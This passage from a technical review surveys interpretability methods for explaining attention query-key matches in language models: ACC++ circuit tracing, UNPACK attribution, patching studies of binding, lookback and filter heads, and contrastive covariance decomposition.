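*Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) uses the attention weight itself instead of the linear stand-in. Its revised method, ACC++, starts from a head, a reading position $q$ and a position $s$ to which the head gives an unusually large weight, defined as more than $2.5/m$ when there are $m$ positions to read from. With 16 tokens, the threshold is about 0.16. The number 2.5 is empirical and, in all three models studied, roughly separates the many nearly uniform attention weights from the few concentrated ones.

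The next step splits the residual vector at $q$ by the component that wrote it, and splits each component's output again along the head's query-side singular vectors. Every combination of a component $c$ and a singular pair $n$ is one candidate signal. A head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small has 118 components before it, counting the token's starting vector, and 64 singular pairs, which makes 7,552 candidates. If $o_{c,q}$ is what component $c$ wrote at $q$, the candidate adds

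$$r_{cn}(j) = \frac{\sigma_n}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\,(u_n^T o_{c,q})(v_n^T x_j)$$

to the score of each position $j$, and these amounts sum exactly to the head's scores.

A separate search covers the key side. Each candidate is everything that component $c$ wrote along $v_n$ at all the positions the head could read from, and its contribution to position $j$ is $\sigma_n (u_n^T x_q)(v_n^T o_{c,j})/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$. Removing a candidate removes it from all these positions at once, so the search correctly excludes a component that wrote the same amount at every position, since it had no effect on the pattern.

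To rank the candidates, ACC++ uses integrated gradients, a general attribution method from 2017. The calculation scales all the scores up together, from zero, where every position gets an equal share, to their true values. Along the way it adds up how much each candidate changes the weight on $s$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{cn} = \int_0^1 p_s(t)\Big[\, r_{cn}(s) - \sum_j p_j(t)\, r_{cn}(j) \Big]\, dt,$$

where $p_j(t)$ is the attention weight of position $j$ when the scores are at a fraction $t$ of their true size. The bracket compares what the candidate adds at $s$ with what it adds on average, with each position counted by its current attention. A candidate that adds 3 points everywhere gets no credit. One that lowers a strong competitor gets credit even if it adds nothing at $s$, which a list of the largest terms in one score would miss. The credits of all candidates add up to the weight on $s$ minus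 an equal share.

ACC++ then deletes candidates in order of credit, recomputing the attention weight after each deletion, until the weight on $s$ falls below $2.5/m$. The deleted candidates are the signals that explain the attention. In the example with eleven positions, reaching this threshold takes about 3.1 points instead of 5.6. The ranking stays fixed during the deletions because Franco and colleagues got worse circuits when they recomputed the ranking after every step.

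To trace a whole circuit, ACC++ starts with the components that directly raise the score of the correct answer. For each attention head among them, it finds the signals behind the head's attention and the components that wrote those signals. It then repeats this for any heads among those components, working back to the first layers. The full trace takes 5 to 10 seconds per prompt for GPT-2 small on a CPU and about a minute for Gemma-2 2B on a GPU.

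### Folding biases and RoPE into the tokens

All of this assumes that a head has one QK matrix with one set of singular vectors. Query and key biases and RoPE both break that assumption. The original ACC handled biases by adding an extra coordinate. For RoPE, it used a separate matrix for each distance between tokens and decomposed each one separately.

ACC++ moves both complications from the matrix into the token vectors. If a head has a query bias $b_Q$, some residual vector produces exactly this bias, because $W_Q$ maps a long vector to a short one and has full rank. The shortest such vector is $c_Q = W_Q^{+} b_Q$, where $W_Q^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which satisfies $W_Q W_Q^{+} = I$. The biased query then equals $W_Q(x_q + c_Q)$, so the bias becomes a shift of the token vector.

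RoPE works similarly. If $R_q$ is the rotation for position $q$, define

$$M_q = W_Q^{+} R_q W_Q, \qquad M_k = W_K^{+} R_k W_K.$$

Then $W_Q M_q x_q = R_q W_Q x_q$, so transforming the token first and applying the ordinary query weights gives the rotated query. The score of a head with both complications is

$$s(q,k) = \frac{\big(M_q(x_q + c_Q)\big)^T\, W_{QK}\, \big(M_k(x_k + c_K)\big)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}},$$

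with a single $W_{QK}$ for every pair of positions. The pseudoinverse is numerically safe only if the weight matrices don't shrink some directions far more than others. *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View*, which explains the derivation, reports that the ratio of the largest to the smallest stretch stays below 1,000 in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B.

The rewriting is exact, but it still depends on position. Position affects the total score only through the distance between the tokens, whereas $M_q$ and $M_k$ depend on each token's absolute position. If the same sentence starts ten tokens later, the score stays the same, but its division among the singular pairs can change. A signal along a particular singular vector in Gemma may therefore mean different things at different positions.

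### Smaller graphs and partly readable signals

The change from ACC to ACC++ makes the most difference in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, its average graph shrinks from 688 nodes to 87 and from 7,086 edges to 215. Most of the remaining signals use a single singular pair. The smaller graphs agree with previously published circuits about as well as the old ones did. Some of the reduction probably comes from ACC++'s more lenient stopping point of 2.5 times an equal share.

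Franco and colleagues then tested whether people could interpret the signals. For each signal, they computed the direction on the other side of the query-key match that scores highest with it under the QK matrix. They searched ordinary text for the token pairs that best fit the two directions and had a language model describe what those pairs have in common. A second model saw only the description and 40 examples, 20 of them top matches and 20 random, and judged whether each example fit. The researchers counted a signal as interpretable if the second model accepted top matches significantly more often than random examples.

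| | GPT-2 small | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals examined | 13,406 | 15,316 | 22,223 |
| Interpretable signals | 63% | 50% | 31% |
| Judge's median accuracy | 70% | 65% | 60% |

Guessing scores 50% on this test and SAE features score 76%, so a typical description of a Gemma signal is only slightly better than no description. The criterion separates signals from noise, as Franco and colleagues acknowledge, but doesn't measure how good a description is. The search for examples also ignores the softmax, so a signal that works by lowering a competing token's score may get a label that has little to do with its role.

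### Different prompts, different signals

ACC++ traces each prompt separately, so it can test whether a model has one circuit per task, as most circuit research assumes. Franco and colleagues wrote 3,000 IOI prompts, combining 15 wordings with two orders of the names, and traced every prompt that a model answered correctly. They then measured how much the circuits overlap, treating each circuit as a set of connections, each labelled with the singular pair it uses.

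GPT-2's circuits fall into two groups according to the order of the names. Pythia's circuits group by wording, and Gemma's don't group cleanly by either. In GPT-2, the difference shows at name mover 9.9. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads write a signal at "Kelly" that the automatic label describes as the second item in a parallel pair. Head 8.6 writes the matching signal at the final "to", and the name mover attends to "Kelly". In ordinary text, the best examples of this signal come mostly from code and formulas, where "2" follows "1" or "Y" follows "X". When the correct name comes first, it can't be the second item, so the name mover relies on more general signals about structure and repetition, some of them written by heads in the first two layers.

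Ge and colleagues had already found, with SAEs, that GPT-2 uses different features for the two orders, so two quite different methods support the same conclusion. Still, "different circuits" may be too strong. The query-side signals at head 9.9 point in roughly opposite directions for the two orders, and Merullo and colleagues could steer the same name mover away from either name by changing the sign of one direction in head 8.6's output. The query side could therefore be one mechanism with two settings. But the key-side signals for the two orders are close to perpendicular, which is harder to explain that way.

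The number of distinct circuits also depends on which components are compared. When the comparison includes only heads and MLP layers, circuits for different prompts look much more alike, and they form clear groups only when it also includes singular pairs. Even then, the published averages put two GPT-2 circuits for prompts with the same name order only about 6% closer to each other than two for prompts with different orders. Much of the variation is between prompts that share a template.

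Some of the differences have simple causes. One of Pythia's templates contains "commuting to the station", so "to" appears twice in the prompt. Pythia's head 4.5, which handles the repeated name in both templates, acts a second time in this one and marks the final "to" as the one that introduces a noun phrase.

Circuits for the same task in different languages also share components but use different signals. Franco and colleagues traced 800 matched IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, using Gemma-2 2B and the multilingual model mGPT. Mostly the same heads and MLP layers appear in all four languages, but the circuits group by language when the comparison includes the singular pairs. In Gemma, the distance between two languages' circuits correlates with how far apart the languages are in syntax and ancestry. However, this correlation is based on only six language pairs, and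 Spanish, French and Portuguese are closely related, so it may reflect little more than the difference between English and the other three.

In a translation prompt, "Mary gave me a book and a card" is followed by "Marie m'a donné un livre et une", and Gemma predicts "carte" with a probability of 0.99. Without the English sentence, the probability is about 0.08. Two heads that attend from "une" to "card" supply 19% of the direct support for "carte" in the trace, and they are absent from the trace for the runner-up, "lettre".

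### What the removal proves

The result is exact for a single head. Given the residual vectors on this prompt, subtracting the listed signals from the head's query input, or from its key input, pushes its attention weight on the chosen token below the threshold. This doesn't depend on trusting a dictionary of features or a label. But the calculation changes only one head's input and holds everything else fixed. If head 8.6 had written nothing along that direction, the layers between it and the name mover would also have received a different input, and might have written something else.

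The list of signals isn't the only possible one either. Suppose the weight falls below the threshold once 3 points are gone, and three components each wrote the same signal, worth 2 points. ACC++ deletes two of them and stops, so the third doesn't appear in the circuit even though it contributed just as much. Greedy deletion also doesn't guarantee the smallest set. Signals that lowered the weight on the chosen token, even large ones, are left off the list because their credit is negative.

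Deleting a signal is a zero ablation, so it also removes anything the component writes on every text. A query-side signal may therefore cause the attention without explaining why the head attends there on this prompt rather than on others. Some of the signals that ACC finds do seem to be written regardless of the prompt. In their 2025 work, Franco and Crovella traced attention sinks on IOI prompts to what they call control signals, which are on the key side in GPT-2 and on the query side in Gemma-2 2B.

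A traced circuit combines many such calculations, and each edge represents only an effect on attention. The trace doesn't follow the content that a head copies or show what an MLP layer responded to when it wrote a signal. Attribution graphs with frozen attention cover both of these, but they don't explain why a head attended where it did.

Testing whether the signals affect the model as a whole requires changing them and running the model. Franco and colleagues did this on the IOI task in all three models, removing signals in one test and boosting them in another. Both edits changed performance substantially, while the same edits to random signals had much weaker effects. The residual vectors kept almost the same direction and length, so the effect doesn't come from moving them far from their usual values. The signals therefore probably matter for the answer. The evidence that they matter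 through the traced heads is weaker, because other components can also read the edited residual stream and random signals are a weak control.

### Attribution without removal

*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) goes further in avoiding interventions. Its method, UNPACK, starts with the model's answer and passes credit backwards through attention and MLP layers until all of it rests on the input tokens. At an attention head, the basic version divides credit among the positions the head read from, then among the components that raised the score there. Unlike ACC++, it can follow copied values as well as queries and keys. It doesn't split a component's output by singular vector, so it identifies the components behind an attention score but not the specific signal they wrote.

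On 100 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, UNPACK gave the most credit to the correct name 97% of the time. This is weak evidence on its own, because the model's answer is a copy of that name. A better test compares the two mentions of the repeated name. The first mention kept its credit and the second lost it, as expected if the model uses the second to detect the repetition. This difference disappeared in control prompts with three different names. The same pattern appeared in Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the largest of which is bigger than any model in the ACC++ experiments.

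The credits depend on conventions, however. In the versions that follow all three routes into a head, the query, key and value each receive a third of the credit, and a fixed floor keeps the shares from becoming extremely large when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Chen and colleagues checked with knockout experiments that their scores for single components predict causal effects. But a path's credit doesn't correspond to any particular change in the model, whereas an ACC++ signal gives a specific prediction about one attention weight, which anyone can check by subtracting the signal from the head's input.

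## Patching experiments on controlled tasks

The methods described so far start from an attention score and work out which features or components produced it. Other studies start from a guess about what a head matches. The researchers write pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, patch activations between them, and check whether the answer changes as predicted. In the best designs, the predicted answer is one that neither prompt would produce by itself, so damage to the model or simply copying an answer between prompts can't explain that answer.

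### Letters in a multiple-choice question

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) stud-ies how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, picks a letter in multiple-choice questions. Each prompt has a question and four options labelled (A) to (D), and ends with "Answer: (". A group of "correct letter" heads attends from the last token to the letter of the correct option and copies that letter into the prediction.

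Each letter comes before the text of its option, so the key at the letter can't encode whether that text is correct, and the query has to supply this information. Lieberum and colleagues found that other heads, which they call content gatherers, move information from the text of the correct option to the last token, where the correct-letter heads compute their queries.

To see what the match consists of, they split each query and key into its average over 1,024 prompts and its deviation from that average. Leaving out the scaling, the attention score becomes

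$$(\bar q + \delta_q)^T(\bar k + \delta_k) = \bar q^T\bar k + \delta_q^T\bar k + \bar q^T\delta_k + \delta_q^T\delta_k.$$

The first two terms are the same at all four letters, so they don't affect the choice between them. The third would matter if some keys encoded "correct" and the average query responded to it. Only the fourth term contained significant information about the right letter. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "correct answer" features at the keys, but its heads attend to the text of an option rather than the letter before it.

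The researchers then compressed the deviations to three dimensions, which kept roughly 65–80% of their variance. To test the compressed version, they took the queries and keys from a prompt with a different right answer, reduced them to these three dimensions, and computed the attention weights. Inserting those weights into the original run at the last token shifted the prediction towards the other prompt's letter as much as using the full queries and keys did. The edit did not change the heads' values, so its effect came entirely from where the heads attended.

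It is not very surprising that three dimensions suffice, because any four points whose average is zero fit into three dimensions. In the head shown as typical, the keys form a tetrahedron with one corner for each letter. It is harder to determine what the corners represent. Lieberum and colleagues guessed "first item in a list", "second item" and so on, and tested this by changing the prompts. Neither using different separators between the options nor deleting the introductory sentence made a significant difference. The two prompts in a swap also differed in length, so the heads probably do not match absolute token positions.

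The three-dimensional subspace seems to combine a general signal for list position with something specific to the usual labels A, B, C and D. If it encoded only list position, it should work equally well with labels such as O, E, B and P. With random capital letters, however, the compressed queries and keys recovered only a third to half of the loss. They still pointed in roughly the same directions as before, but their deviations from the average were smaller. The score multiplies the two deviations, so halving both cuts a lead of 4 points to 1, and the right letter then gets less than 3 times as much attention as a competitor instead of 55 times. Number labels were a less useful test because Chinchilla itself did poorly with them and the heads hardly attended to the numbers.

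### Binding a name to a fact

A prompt with several people and several facts raises a similar problem, because the model has to keep track of which fact belongs to whom. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used prompts such as "Alice lives in the capital city of France", followed by the same sentence about Bob and Thailand, and asked which city one of them lives in. They proposed that the model adds a binding vector to both members of a pair. The activation at "France" would then be

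$$f(\text{France}) + b_1,$$

where $f$ represents the country and $b_1$ marks the first pair, whatever the pair contains. "Thailand" would carry $b_2$ in the same way. Names have binding vectors of their own, which need not equal those of the countries.

This predicts that one can swap the bindings without changing the countries. Feng and Steinhardt estimated $b_2 - b_1$ by averaging the difference between second and first countries over 500 samples, so that the countries themselves averaged out. They added the result at "France" and subtracted it at "Thailand". The model, LLaMA-30B, should now place Alice in Bangkok.

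| Edit | Correct about the first person | Correct about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' binding vectors | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the names' binding vectors | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |
| Exchange both, using random vectors of the same length | 97% | 100% |

These accuracies are corrected for the model's general preference for some answers. If the edits had only made the model's answers random, accuracy would have fallen to about 50%. Instead, it fell to almost zero because the model confidently gave the other person's city. The fourth row is even better evidence, since it combines two edits that each reverse the answer, and they cancel.

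Binding vectors also work across tasks. With three pairs in the prompt, Feng and Steinhardt removed the binding vectors and inserted ones from other tasks. Vectors from a task about people's favorite foods restored accuracy to 80%, and vectors from one about colored shapes restored it to 71%, compared with 88% for the task's own vectors and 31% for random ones. In another experiment, they swapped the positions that the rotary embedding assigns to the two names or the two countries, and the answers barely changed. The model therefore doesn't pair a name with a country by their distance in the text. But $b_1$ and $b_2$ could still encode order more abstractly, as "first pair" and "second pair".

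These experiments do not measure attention. The edits change a token's residual vectors in every layer, so they affect both keys and values. Since the information about each country stays at its own token, the natural explanation for the reversed answers is that some head attends to the other country. Feng and Steinhardt speculate that certain heads compare binding vectors.

One exception was a multiple-choice task with the options before the question, where a fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter model stored each option's label directly at the option's text and used no separate binding vector. A model can therefore put different information into its keys even when tasks are closely related.

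### Retrieval by order, by word and by pointer

With two or three pairs, order alone explains the answers well. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on longer lists of up to 20 groups. They compared three accounts of the signal that the model uses at the last token to retrieve the answer. A positional signal gives the group's place in the list. A lexical signal gives the word in the question, so the model retrieves whatever is bound to that word. A reflexive signal points directly to the answer's own token.

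Their prompts separate all three. The original prompt is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Tim loves. The second prompt is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Ann loves. The researchers copied the last token's residual vector from the second prompt into the first, in the last layer before the model retrieves the answer.

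| Signal in the copied vector | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Positional: the second group | jam |
| Lexical: the word "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive: a pointer to "pie" | pie |
| No usable signal | tea |

In lists of 20 groups, the positional signal almost entirely determined the answer when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list. When it pointed to the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma-2 2B's answers, and many other answers came from groups near the one it indicated. In the middle, the model also relied on the other two signals, mainly the lexical signal when the answer was the last item in its group and the reflexive signal when it was the first.

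The reason is that attention only runs backwards. Suppose the question is "Who loves tea?" For a lexical match, the key at "Tim" would have to record that Tim's partner is "tea", but the model processes "Tim" before it reaches "tea". Instead, the earlier "tea" token stores a pointer to "Tim", the "tea" in the question retrieves it, and the last token uses it to find "Tim". Experiments that block attention support this account. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues stopped the word in the question from attending to its earlier mention and the token after it in layers 8–12, accuracy on questions that need the reflexive signal fell to 6%. On questions that can use the lexical signal, accuracy was still 90% when they stopped the word from attending to any of the listed items in any layer.

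A reflexive pointer to "pie" is hard to tell apart from the answer "pie". To separate them, the researchers replaced "pie" in the second prompt with "cod". The patched model didn't answer "cod", which is the expected result if the copied vector contained a pointer, because "cod" appears nowhere in the original prompt. Patching one layer later did produce "cod", because by then the vector held the retrieved answer. This narrow window of layers also suggests that the copied vector acts mainly through the queries of the next layers, although MLP layers read it too.

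Gur-Arieh and colleagues then predicted Gemma's answers by adding the three signals. They scored each group using a bell curve centered on the position indicated by the positional signal, and added a fixed bonus if the lexical or reflexive signal pointed to that group. The curve was widest for positions in the middle of the list. The similarity between the predicted distribution over the groups and Gemma's actual one averaged 0.95, where 1 means identical. Predicting from exact position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from treating all groups as equally likely.

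This sum resembles an attention score in which each signal in the query matches a different part of the key. But the sum describes the model's output, and the researchers didn't decompose any head's score. They also saw interactions that a plain sum leaves out. For example, the lexical signal had a larger effect when it pointed near the position that the positional signal indicated.

### The lookback mechanism

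Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, went further in tracing how an order signal gets into both a query and a key. They tested Llama-3-70B-Instruct on short stories about what characters believe. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither can see what the other does. The model has to report what Bob believes the bottle contains.

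They call the proposed mechanism a lookback. The model makes two copies of a signal, here an "ordering ID" that records whether something came first or second among its kind. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token next to some information worth retrieving. The other, the pointer, reaches a later token. When the pointer enters a head's query and the address enters its key, the two match, and the head brings the information forward. For Bob's bottle, this happens twice:

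1. The token "Bob" carries the ID "first character" and "bottle" carries "first object". Copies of both IDs move to the token "beer", which has its own ID, "first drink".
2. The question mentions Bob and the bottle again, so copies of their IDs also reach the last token. There they match the copies at "beer", and a head retrieves "first drink".
3. "First drink" now serves as a pointer itself. It matches the same ID at "beer", and a head in a later layer retrieves the word "beer".

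The third step can be tested by patching between two stories. In the first, the question is about Carla's cup and the answer is "coffee". In the second, Carla and the cup come first, and her drink is tea. If the last token in the second story holds only the ID "first drink" before the final retrieval, copying its vector into the first story should produce "beer", which is the first drink there but the wrong answer in both stories. Prakash and colleagues consistently found this in their 80 test cases when they patched any layer from 34 to 52. After layer 56, the same swap produced "tea" in every case. The retrieval must therefore happen between layers 52 and 56.

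The researchers also tested whether the two copies of an ID have to match. When they swapped the IDs at the character and object tokens in layers 20–34, the model switched drinks only if they also froze the vectors at the drink tokens. Without the freeze, the new IDs reached both the pointer and the address, so the two still matched and the answer stayed the same.

Stories in which one character can see the other give even clearer evidence of a match. These prompts include a sentence about who can observe whom, which determines whether the model answers "unknown" or names a drink. Patching that sentence changed the answer in layers 10–23, while patching the question and the tokens after it changed the answer only after layer 31. In layers 24–31, the answer changed only when both were patched together. This would be expected if the pointer and address already exist as separate copies in those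 layers but a head has not yet matched them. What the head retrieves in this case is less clear.

Prakash and colleagues infer these matches from the model's answers and never measure a head's attention weights. They show that the query weights of heads in later layers align with the subspace that holds the pointer for the final retrieval, but this is a correlation. They found the subspaces by training a mask to produce the predicted answer, which risks the inflated effects that Tanyel and Ayvaz describe for learned directions. But swapping the whole residual vector gave the same results, so the main conclusions don't depend on the learned subspaces.

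The same swaps worked in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. The experimenters could repeat only some of the tests on BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories. Those tests gave similar layer ranges for the pointer and the final answer, but the pointer occupied a substantially different subspace. A mechanism can therefore be general even though no single direction carries its signal, which limits what we can learn from labeling one direction. Most of the stories have only two characters, so they don't test the long lists in which order alone becomes unreliable.

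### Queries that carry a criterion

In all these cases, heads match items by their position or identity in the prompt. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) examines matching by meaning. A typical prompt contains a list (a bus, a peach, a scooter, a phone and a pen), a request for the fruit, and a final "Answer:". In the middle layers of Llama-3.3-70B, certain heads attend from the last token to "Peach". The researchers call them filter heads and propose that their queries encode the criterion "is a fruit", while the keys encode what each item is.

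To test this, they took the heads' queries from a prompt that asks for a fruit and inserted them into a prompt with a different list and a question about vehicles. As predicted, the model then chose the fruit from the new list in 86% of cases. The swap used 79 heads, fewer than 2% of the model's heads, and the same swap in 79 random heads never worked. Changing a single head often had too little effect, partly because other heads compensated.

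Sharma and colleagues selected the heads by training a mask to make this same swap succeed, so some success was expected. Heads selected on categories of objects also worked for other criteria, which is more informative.

| Criterion moved to the new list | Model chose the matching item |
|---|---|
| Type of object | 86% |
| Person's profession | 84% |
| Country of a landmark | 58% |
| Person's nationality | 50% |
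| Rhymes with a given word | 4% |

The failure on rhymes suggests that these heads match meanings rather than arbitrary properties of a word. The swap still worked 80% of the time when the first prompt's list contained no fruit, so the queries don't simply encode the expected answer. Adding the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle" made the model pick an item that satisfied either criterion in 65% of cases. Because the attention score is linear in the query, each item receives the sum of its scores for the two queries.

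A second experiment tested the keys. After inserting the query for "fruit", the researchers swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item but left the values in place. If the head finds the fruit through its key, it should now attend to the unrelated item and copy that item's name. The model chose the unrelated item in 432 of 552 cases (78%). Among the swaps described here, this is the most direct test of a query-key match, because it edits the query and the key separately and each edit can affect only the attention of the chosen heads. The researchers also show examples of a head's attention moving as predicted, but all the percentages are based on the model's answers.

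To test whether the model needs these heads, the researchers forced the heads to attend only to the start of the text. Accuracy fell to 22.5%, compared with 99.6% when they did the same to an equal number of random heads. In a similar test, accuracy was still 90% on counting and 99% on questions about whether a list contains some kind of item, so the model must have other ways to do those tasks.

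Even when the task is to choose an item, moving the queries has almost no effect if the question comes before the list. The model can then check each item as it reads it and store the result there as a flag, so the last token only has to find the flagged item. Sharma and colleagues removed these flags by replacing each item's residual vectors with ones from a neutral text. Accuracy dropped to 46% with the question first but stayed at 96% with the question last. The flag plays much the same role as Haiku's "correct answer" feature. So for the same list and question, the order of the prompt affects whether the decisive information is the criterion in the query or the stored result in the key.

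### Whether the swaps act through attention

Patching experiments control the alternatives much better than attribution on a single prompt. But some isolate attention more closely than others, because they replace only a head's queries or keys rather than a whole residual vector.

| Study | What the main swap replaces | Can it act outside the edited heads' attention? |
|---|---|---|
| Lieberum and colleagues | Attention weights, computed from compressed queries and keys | No |
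| Feng and Steinhardt | Part of the residual vectors at names or countries | Yes |
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues | The residual vector at the last token | Yes |
| Prakash and colleagues | Residual vectors at story, question or last tokens | Yes |
| Sharma and colleagues | Queries, and in one test also keys | No |

Only Lieberum and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues examined attention patterns directly, and even they scored their swaps by the model's answer. Wang and colleagues had already measured changes in attention weights when they patched GPT-2. Scoring by the answer remains common even when the edits are very narrow. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), about models that read images as well as text, recomputes a single head's attention scores with the keys from another image, without affecting the other three heads that share those keys. It then ranks all 1,152 heads by how much this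 edit changes the model's preference between two answers. A head whose attention changes a lot would rank low if other heads compensated or if its output had little effect on the answer.

The tasks are also artificial, and most of the tests include only prompts that the model answers correctly. Ordinary text may rarely contain a clean list with exactly one fruit.

Experimenters choose which property to test, and a swap can rule out only the alternatives that their prompts distinguish. Position seemed to explain retrieval fully in short lists, but not in longer ones. If a list contains a bus, a peach, a scooter, a phone and a pen, a swap can't distinguish "is a fruit" from "is food" or "is a plant", because the peach is the only item that matches any of them. Moving a whole query also moves everything else it contains, so the swap shows that the query contains the criterion but not which dimensions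 carry it.

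## Isolating one feature by comparing matched and mismatched keys

A query in Llama 3.1-8B is a 128-dimensional vector, and a criterion such as "is a fruit" might take up one dimension or fifty. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) finds the relevant dimensions by comparing keys that match a query on one property with keys that don't.

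### The method

An attention score is a single number, so it hides which parts of the query $\mathbf q = W_Q x_q$ and the key $\mathbf k = W_K x_k$ produced it. The outer product $\mathbf q\mathbf k^T$ keeps that information. It is a square table in which the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the $i$-th number of the query times the $j$-th number of the key. Lee and colleagues average this table over many pairs that match on the property, average it again over pairs that don't, and subtract:

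$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf q\mathbf k^T \,\big|\, \text{match}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf q\mathbf k^T \,\big|\, \text{mismatch}\big].$$

They call $\Delta C$ the contrastive covariance, using "covariance" loosely because they don't first subtract the means of the queries and keys. A singular value decomposition gives $\Delta C = \sum_n \sigma_n u_n v_n^T$. They estimate the property's rank, the number of dimensions it occupies, by counting how many of the largest singular values are needed for their squares to make up 99% of the total. If the rank is $r$, the first $r$ vectors $u_n$ span the property's subspace in the queries, and the first $r$ vectors $v_n$ span its subspace in the keys.

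The choice of matched and mismatched pairs determines what the resulting directions mean, whereas the singular vectors of the QK matrix depend only on the weights and have to be interpreted afterwards.

Subtracting a background to reveal a pattern is an older idea. *Exploring patterns enriched in a dataset with contrastive principal component analysis* introduced contrastive principal component analysis, which looks for directions in which one dataset varies a lot and a background dataset varies little. *PRISM-Δ* (2026), which steers models towards highlighted parts of a prompt, also subtracts one cross-covariance from another to remove directions shared by both conditions.

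### Why the other properties cancel

Suppose queries and keys encode two properties. The first has the value $z$ at the query and $z'$ at the key, and the second has the values $w$ and $w'$:

$$\mathbf q = Q_1 z + Q_2 w, \qquad \mathbf k = K_1 z' + K_2 w'.$$

The matrices $Q_1$, $Q_2$, $K_1$ and $K_2$ determine where the head puts each property. Multiplying out gives four terms:

$$\mathbf q\mathbf k^T = Q_1 z z'^T K_1^T + Q_1 z w'^T K_2^T + Q_2 w z'^T K_1^T + Q_2 w w'^T K_2^T.$$

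The two middle terms average to zero if the properties are independent of each other and each has an average of zero. The last term doesn't vanish in general, but it has the same average in both conditions if the researcher gives the matching and the mismatching key the same value of $w'$. Subtraction then removes it, which leaves

$$\Delta C = Q_1\Big(\mathbb{E}[z z^T] - \mathbb{E}[z z'^T \mid z' \neq z]\Big)K_1^T.$$

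If $z$ is a list of $r$ independent values of $+1$ or $-1$, the bracketed expression is the identity matrix times $2^r/(2^r-1)$. The rank of $\Delta C$ is then $r$, as long as the head doesn't map the property into fewer than $r$ dimensions.

For a small case, take a head whose queries and keys have two numbers each. Let $a$ be $+1$ for animals and $-1$ for vehicles, let $b$ be $+1$ for singular words and $-1$ for plural ones, and let

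$$\mathbf q = (2a,\ b), \qquad \mathbf k = (a',\ 3b').$$

We want the part of the match that concerns animals and vehicles. Suppose query and key agree in number in three quarters of the pairs, whether or not they agree in category, so that $bb'$ averages 0.5. Then

$$\begin{bmatrix} 2 & 0\\ 0 & 1.5\end{bmatrix} - \begin{bmatrix} -2 & 0\\ 0 & 1.5\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 4 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{bmatrix}.$$

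The result has rank 1 and points along the first coordinate on both sides, as it should. If the mismatched pairs agreed in number only half the time, their lower-right entry would be 0, leaving 1.5 there in the difference. The larger singular value would then account for only 88% of the sum of squares, and the method would yield a two-dimensional "category" that is partly about number. The method therefore depends on how well the researcher has matched the pairs.

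The diagonal entries of $\mathbf q\mathbf k^T$ sum to the dot product of query and key. The diagonal of $\Delta C$ therefore sums to the average score difference, matching minus mismatching pairs, before scaling, which is 4 points here. Each pair of singular vectors contributes $\sigma_n\, u_n^T v_n$ to that difference, which is zero if $u_n$ and $v_n$ are perpendicular, however large $\sigma_n$ is. So a large singular value shows that part of the query varies together with part of the key, but not that this affects the score. Showing that the head uses the property also requires checking that the two subspaces are aligned, or editing them.

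### A test with known answers

Lee and colleagues first tried the method on a single attention head that they trained. Each of 16 positions holds a vector that encodes random values of two hidden properties and one of ten labels. The vector at the reading position has the same values of both properties as one of the 16, but encodes them through different random matrices. The head has to attend to the matching position and report its label. It reached 99% accuracy in most settings, and about 85% when the properties were continuous and the head had only 8 dimensions.

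When the two properties together needed fewer dimensions than the head had, the method correctly recovered the rank of each. It also recovered the geometry of the properties. A property made of three binary values has eight possible settings, and in the recovered subspace the keys fell on the eight corners of a cube, with each query on the same corner as the keys it had to match.

The researchers then used subspace swaps to exchange the recovered key-side part of a property between the correct position and a random target position. On 51,200 test samples, exchanging both properties moved all the attention from the correct position to the target. Swapping random subspaces of the same size had a smaller effect, but it is not a neutral control in a head this small. On average, a random subspace of $r$ dimensions carries $r/d_{\text{head}}$ of the difference between the two positions' scores.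 The properties have ranks 3 and 5, so together they take up 8 of the head's 16 dimensions, and swapping a random subspace of that size exchanges half the difference on average, enough to make the two scores equal. Lee and colleagues note that random swaps work better as the combined rank approaches the size of the head, because they then exchange nearly the whole key.

When the properties need more dimensions than the head has, the head mixes them. The simplest example is a one-dimensional head that has to match two binary properties, each equal to 1 or −1, with $\mathbf q = a + b$ and $\mathbf k = a' + b'$. A query with $a = b = 1$ gives the fully matching key a score of 4, a half-matching key 0 and the opposite key −4, so the head favors the full match. A query with $a = 1$ and $b = -1$ is zero, so every key scores 0. The contrastive covariance is 2 for either property, and both properties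 share the head's one dimension, so the method can't separate them.

To look for mixing in the trained heads, Lee and colleagues calculated how strongly each component of a property at the query interacts with each component at the key. These are the factors $f_i^T W_{QK} f_j$ from the sum over feature pairs, but here the true features are known. In crowded heads with continuous properties, components of one property interacted with components of the other. Lee and colleagues suggest that the softmax makes this tolerable, because the right key only needs the highest score.

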